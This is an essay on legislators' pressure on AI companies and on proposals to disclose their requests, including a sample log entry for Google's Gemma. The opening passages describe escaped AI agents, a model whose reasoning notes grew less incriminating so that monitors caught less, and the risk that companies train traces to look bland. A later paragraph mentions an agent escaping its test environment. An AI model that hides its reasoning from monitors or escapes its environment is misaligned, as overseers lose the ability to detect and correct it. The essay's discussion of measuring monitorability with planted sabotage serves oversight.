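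A badly chosen question from Congress could encourage this. The House Democrats asked OpenAI for the reasoning traces from the Hugging Face attack, or at least an account of whether the agents had thought about avoiding detection. That is a sensible request about one past event. But if legislators began judging each new model by how often its reasoning traces contained something sinister, companies could improve their scores by making the traces blander.

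Astra's notes became less incriminating, and its monitors became less effective. OpenAI's summary doesn't attribute this to training of this kind, and Blumenthal suggests in his letter that the cause was the changes in Astra's design. Congress is unlikely to be the cause, because the first public letters about the incident went out only five weeks before Astra's release, when OpenAI was already testing the model.

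Blumenthal asked about monitorability itself, which doesn't reward a company for scrubbing its model's notes. A company that did so would do worse on a test with planted sabotage, since the monitor would miss more of it. Legislators would therefore do much better to request the share of planted sabotage the monitor catches than the number of alarming passages. They may not have long to request it. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems might communicate in ways people can't follow, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," according to Liu, referring to an OpenAI model that researchers had studied the year before.

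### Reading the answers

Few members of Congress employ anyone who could evaluate an AI model, and the letters contain some mistakes that an expert might have caught. Blumenthal did not distinguish between Astra's ability to evade monitors and its inclination to do so. He also wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that OpenAI had given its outside investigators data on a single week. Casar described six days of access to data covering 18 days, so he or Blumenthal may have confused the length of the investigators' access with the period the data covered.

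On the whole, though, the questions were good. Blumenthal's office asked about recurrent depth six days after Astra's release because researchers, some of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had explained the danger on social media. The House Democrats asked whether the escaped models had the same safety training as OpenAI's public ones, and whether the company had followed its own rules on safeguards. OpenAI replied with a lot of technical material, and within two days Casar named nine things that were missing from it.

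A congressional office can tell when a company hasn't answered, but it is much harder for the office to check whether an answer is true, because that requires running the models and reading the logs. Van Hollen tried to solve this by asking for federal cybersecurity agencies to be brought in. In November, Kelly called for "independent examiners in these companies." Without a law, OpenAI decides whether to let examiners in, how long they stay and which weeks of the records they can read.

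## What legislators and companies should disclose

The public can read both sides of OpenAI's exchange with the House Democrats, but in other exchanges it usually sees only the first letter. A senator publishes a demand to add pressure but gains little by publishing an answer that makes the company look reasonable, and the company would rather not prolong the story. Apple's January answer about Grok, for example, stayed private until April.

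Phone calls and meetings leave even less of a record. Katie Harbath and Matt Perault both spent years on Facebook's public policy team. In a 2023 essay for the Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, they wrote that officials had jawboned them "Repeatedly. Routinely." while they worked there. Nobody from an AI company seems to have published a similar account.

### What is public now

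Several companies publish changes to their models' instructions. OpenAI posts dated versions of its Model Spec and a changelog, and Anthropic posts dated system prompts for its Claude apps. xAI has posted Grok's prompts since May 2025, when it blamed an unauthorized edit for the chatbot's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa.

None of these records seems to name anyone outside the company who asked for a change. If a senator's complaint led Anthropic to add a sentence to Claude's prompt, a reader could find the sentence and its date but could only guess that the complaint was the reason. A change to post-training or to an output filter might not appear in any public record.

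Companies also report on requests from governments, but these reports don't usually cover demands to change how a model answers. At the October 2025 hearing where Senator Blackburn complained about Gemma, Google's Markham Erickson said the company publishes data twice a year on government requests to remove content, according to Lima-Strong. He listed legislators among the people who make such requests, and welcomed legislation to make the government's dealings with companies more transparent. But Google designed that report for content like videos and search results, which it can count and take down one at a time, so demands to change a model's answers don't fit well. The equivalent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly count government demands for users' data.

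On December 16, 2025, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Chris Coons and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Character.AI, xAI and Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. They wanted the companies to commit to timely, consistent disclosures when releasing models, and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' emotional health, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), published by Britt's office.

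In their letter to OpenAI, included in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, senators called system cards and similar reports "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models." They complained that these reports sometimes come out after the product does and follow no standard format. They also objected that developers decide for themselves which releases are major, and may not update a report when they change a model already in use. The last complaint matters most here because changes made after a legislator's letter will often be to models already in use.

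The senators set a deadline of January 8, 2026. It isn't clear how the eight companies answered or whether any of them changed its practices as a result. OpenAI's September 2026 revision of GPT-6 Astra's system card is roughly what the senators wanted, but nothing links it to their letter, sent nine months earlier.

### What the law already requires

A week before the senators' deadline, a California law called SB 53 made some of these disclosures compulsory. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and justify the change. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. All covered developers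 must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

SB 53 is mostly about catastrophes, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An invented accusation against a senator is nowhere near that. Gemma is also too small to count as a frontier model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters and learned from 14 trillion fragments, so its training took about

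6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

calculations, or 2% of the threshold. The law covers Google's largest models, but even for those Google doesn't have to disclose who asked for a change.

Federal lobbying law requires companies to disclose their attempts to influence the government, but not the government's attempts to influence them. Their lobbyists file quarterly reports on the issues they raised and whether they contacted the House, the Senate or an agency. But a company's testimony to a committee and its written answers to a senator's request for specific information don't count as lobbying.

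### Who would have to report under the main proposals

Americans seem uneasy about government pressure on technology companies. *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?* (Calvert, 2026) describes an April 2026 poll of 1,000 people for FIRE, in which 77% were at least somewhat concerned about the federal government pressing technology companies for unrestricted access to their products for mass surveillance. The figure was 75% for the government pressing social media companies to suppress certain viewpoints. Neither question was about officials changing a chatbot's answers, and respondents were probably thinking of the president and federal agencies more than a senator writing a letter, so the poll supports disclosure only indirectly.

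Most proposals for disclosure began with social media. FIRE's *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024) is a draft bill under which the White House budget office would post a description or copy of each message to a platform within 72 hours, along with the reason for the message and the law that authorized it. The draft covers staff of executive agencies and government contractors, but not members of Congress. It doesn't mention AI, although FIRE has since described it as covering chatbots. That reading may be too broad, because the draft concerns content "published" on a platform, which may not include an answer that only one user sees.

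Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drafted a stricter bill for the Knight Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* (2023). Officials would have to report each request, including any made through somebody else, by the end of the next business day or risk dismissal and a fine of up to $10,000. The company would then have to tell the affected user. But the bill covers only requests to limit or cut off somebody's service because of protected speech. An official who asked a company to stop its model from criticizing a tariff wouldn't have to report it, because the request wouldn't restrict anyone's service.

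In *Trust the Process* (Knight Institute, 2023), Perault proposes that companies build an online portal for officials' requests, much like the ones police use to request user data, and refuse to act on requests that arrive any other way. A member of Congress could still tell a company about a constituent's bad experience however she liked, but the company could act on a request from her only if she made it through the portal. Companies would publish data on the requests and their responses. A president can't impose this procedure on Congress by executive order, but a company could adopt it voluntarily. Perault argues that if a company wrote the procedure into its terms of service and then broke it, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception.

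He concedes that a portal for individual posts wouldn't help much when officials want a company to change its policies. That is a serious drawback for AI, because retraining a model in response to one complaint can change millions of answers. The portal would have to accept requests about a model's general behavior to be of much use.

The proposal closest to becoming law is the JAWBONE Act from Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden. As introduced, the bill names AI systems and covers adding, altering or removing what they generate (U.S. Senate, *JAWBONE Act*, 2026). Agencies would file their communications at least every 120 days, and a public website would summarize each one and identify any request for a change. People harmed by coercion could sue for damages, even if the coercion failed (Calvert, *The JAWBONE Act*, 2026).

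| | SMART Act | Duffield's bill | Perault's portal | JAWBONE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | White House budget office | The official who made the request | Companies and government | Federal agencies |
| What the public sees | Copy or description, with reason and legal authority | The request, without the affected person's name | Data on requests and outcomes | Summary, with any request for a change |
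| Deadline | 72 hours | About two business days | Regular reports | Agencies file at least every 120 days |
| Main exceptions | Running the government's own accounts | Material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act | None specified | Classified material, child sexual abuse material, lawful investigations, the government's own use of a system |
| Members of Congress? | No | No | Yes, if the company adopts it | No |
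| AI models? | Probably | Rarely | Could be added | Yes |

Suppose an agency official had privately sent Google a letter like Blackburn's on the same day, October 30, 2025. Under FIRE's draft, the public would have learned of it by November 2. Under the JAWBONE Act, the agency could have waited until February 27, 2026 to file it. Google took Gemma off AI Studio on October 31, so neither bill would have required disclosure before the company acted, but a delay of three days is much more acceptable than one of four months.

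The Cato Institute supports the JAWBONE Act but objects that the public would see only summaries and that the bill sets no clear punishment for officials who fail to report.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on September 16, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Three Democrats voted for it, including Schatz and Edward Markey, who have both sent AI companies letters that the bill's public log wouldn't cover. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it. Cruz will no longer chair the committee from January, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, tried to remove AI companies from the bill.

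Congress couldn't extend the bill to its own members just by adding them to the definitions. A company that felt threatened would submit its complaint through a website, which would forward it to the agency's inspector general and the leaders of two congressional committees. No inspector general supervises senators, and a complaint about one of those committee leaders would go to that same leader.

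Another bill, from Senator Eric Schmitt, would have agencies' inspectors general describe contacts with platforms in their semiannual reports, according to ArcaMax. In 2021 Marco Rubio, then a senator, proposed giving companies seven days to disclose a government's request about moderating content and fining them $50,000 for each day they failed to comply, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Rubio's approach is more promising for disclosing pressure from Congress, because the company receives every request, whoever sends it, and only the company knows what it changed.

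### An entry for each request

AI companies could start publishing records of legislators' requests without waiting for a law. A company would add an entry whenever a legislator or a legislator's staff asked it, by letter, by phone or at a hearing, to change what a model does or who can use it. Requests only for information wouldn't need an entry.

The company should also log the requests it refuses. Suppose that in one year it grants 12 requests from the majority party and 6 from the minority. A log of changes alone wouldn't show whether the company favors the majority or the majority simply asked more often. If each party made 30 requests, the company granted 40% of the majority's and 20% of the minority's, but if the majority made 60 and the minority 30, it granted 20% of each. Unequal rates wouldn't prove favoritism, since one party's complaints may have been better founded, but they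 would help researchers choose which decisions to examine.

This is what an entry for Gemma could contain, using what is public:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Senator Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee |
| Dates of request | Hearing on October 29, 2025; letters dated October 30 and November 19. Any private calls: unknown |
| Output complained of | Invented accusations of sexual crimes against Blackburn and Robby Starbuck, with false links. Model version and settings: unknown |
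| Change requested | Shut the model down; remove the false material and prevent more like it |
| Layer changed | Access through one website, on October 31. No retraining or filter announced; any unannounced change: unknown |
| Scope | Everyone using Gemma in AI Studio. API access and downloaded copies unaffected |
| Reason under the behavior policy | Google said non-developers were asking factual questions, which it hadn't intended. Policy provision relied on: unknown |
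| Test results before and after | None published. Whether Google ran any: unknown |
| Other pressure at the time | Starbuck's lawsuit |
| Company's reply | Sent in November; known mainly from Blackburn's account of it |

Google could supply most of the missing information from its own records in an afternoon. The test results would be the most useful part, though they would take longer if Google never ran the tests. If the results covered people who never complained, readers could tell whether a change fixed the problem generally, fixed it only for those who complained or, as seems true of Gemma, did neither.

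When giving its reason for a change, the company should cite a version of the policy that existed before the complaint. If no existing rule supported the change, the company should admit that in the entry and explain why the new rule should apply to everyone. The lack of an existing rule wouldn't prove appeasement, since a complaint can expose a real gap in a policy.

Blackburn's office could probably supply some of the other missing details. Legislators who complain about an output should publish the exact question, the date, the model and settings, and how many attempts it took to get that output. Without these details, the public can't easily judge whether there was a fault. Gathering them might also have shown Missouri's attorney general whether Microsoft's chatbot had given the answer he complained about.

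Legislators should also post the company's reply beside their letter and disclose any private request that followed. They should say where the complaint came from, especially if a company's competitor supplied it. Stating in the letter that it has no legal force would also help. The JAWBONE Act lists such a disclaimer among the factors for deciding whether an official coerced a company. Other factors include whether the message was private and whether it led the company to act against its own policies.

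### Objections

Cantwell worries that rules against jawboning will discourage useful contact. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. Because no federal AI standard requires the company to do this, she argued, the request could be illegal and the employee could be sued. Cruz disagreed with that reading, according to Roll Call, but agreed to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. Cantwell's amendment, which would also have removed the public database, lost by 15 votes to 13.

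She seems to be wrong about a plain request, because the bill's original text requires the official to take, threaten or imply some harmful action. But "imply" is vague, and a cautious employee might decide not to make the call. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the same committee that officials, including members of Congress, have a right to press their agendas in public, and that this isn't coercion even when it influences a company (*Testimony of Harold Feld*, 2025).

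Logging contacts without penalizing them would discourage much less contact than a right to sue. The employee could still make the call, and the log would show that somebody had asked for less detail about uranium enrichment, which few people would find scandalous. Duffield similarly argues for disclosure over prohibition, because nobody has to decide whether a message was coercive before publishing it. Some officials would still keep quiet to avoid appearing in the log. This is a real drawback, but officials who would make a request only in secret are often the ones the public most needs to know about.

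Security is a better reason for withholding details, because an entry that explained how an agent escaped its test environment could help somebody repeat the attack. The company can publish the sender, the date and the layer it changed, and hold back the technical description until it has fixed the flaw. SB 53 similarly lets a company redact its published documents to protect security, but the company must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal and keep the full version for five years. The JAWBONE Act would also require the government to restore redacted text once the reason for secrecy had passed.

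Complaints about children need more protection, since even a conversation with the name removed may identify a child to classmates. These entries should describe only the type of failure, such as advice on hiding an eating disorder, and give test results from invented conversations. The same care makes sense for false accusations, because repeating them in full in the log would spread them further, and an ordinary person might not want to appear in it at all.

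If a law required companies to publish these entries, some would probably challenge it as compelled speech, and they would have a decent case against parts of it. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish a senator's letter and the date of a change is easier to defend than a duty to explain the company's reasons, because the letter and the date are plain facts. Congress could avoid most of the problem by putting the duty on officials, or companies could publish the entries voluntarily. Google has already told the Senate that it favors more transparency about the government's side of these exchanges, so it would be awkward for Google to refuse to disclose its own side.

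Legislative immunity limits what a court could do to a member who failed to report, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing a letter it receives. The Federal Communications Commission offers a precedent for leaving disclosure to the recipient. When a member of Congress sends it a substantial message clearly meant to affect a pending decision, the commission's rules generally put the message on the public record. Each chamber could also require its members to post their letters and the replies, since the Constitution lets the House and Senate set their own rules and punish members who break them. Committees would still need some secrecy early in an investigation, for instance to protect a whistleblower, but the exception for requests that seek only information would cover most of these cases.

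### Changes that would never appear in the log

Companies could also fill in the form dishonestly. Google could give a respectable reason for removing a model whatever its real motive, and the employees who write the entry may not know what the executives were thinking. Requiring companies to include an older policy and test results would make a false reason harder to defend, because outsiders could compare it with what the company did. For example, if a company claimed to have improved accuracy for everyone, the test results could show that only answers about one senator had changed. But when a change is both justified and politically convenient, the form won't show which reason mattered more.

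The law could make this worse. Schmitt's second bill, which Cruz promised to take up in committee, would strip social media platforms of their legal protection for users' posts if they made content decisions based on government communications. It has exceptions for legitimate law enforcement and national security. If Congress extended that idea to AI companies, an entry that honestly reported a senator's influence would become evidence against the company, so companies would be safest leaving the senator out.

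A public log might also encourage more letters. Senators already issue press releases when a company gives way, and an official record of concessions would give them something to campaign on. Including refusals would weaken that incentive a little, since few politicians want to advertise those. Publishing the test results would help more, because a senator could claim credit for a general repair but would find it harder to boast about a patch that protected only the senator.

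The log would miss any change that nobody requested. A company that expects trouble from a new committee chair can soften its model's answers about her before she takes over, and it would have no letter, call or meeting to record. Engineers who have seen several complaints from legislators may start avoiding the subject without being told to. To detect such changes, outsiders would have to test whether the models' answers had become more lenient toward people in power.
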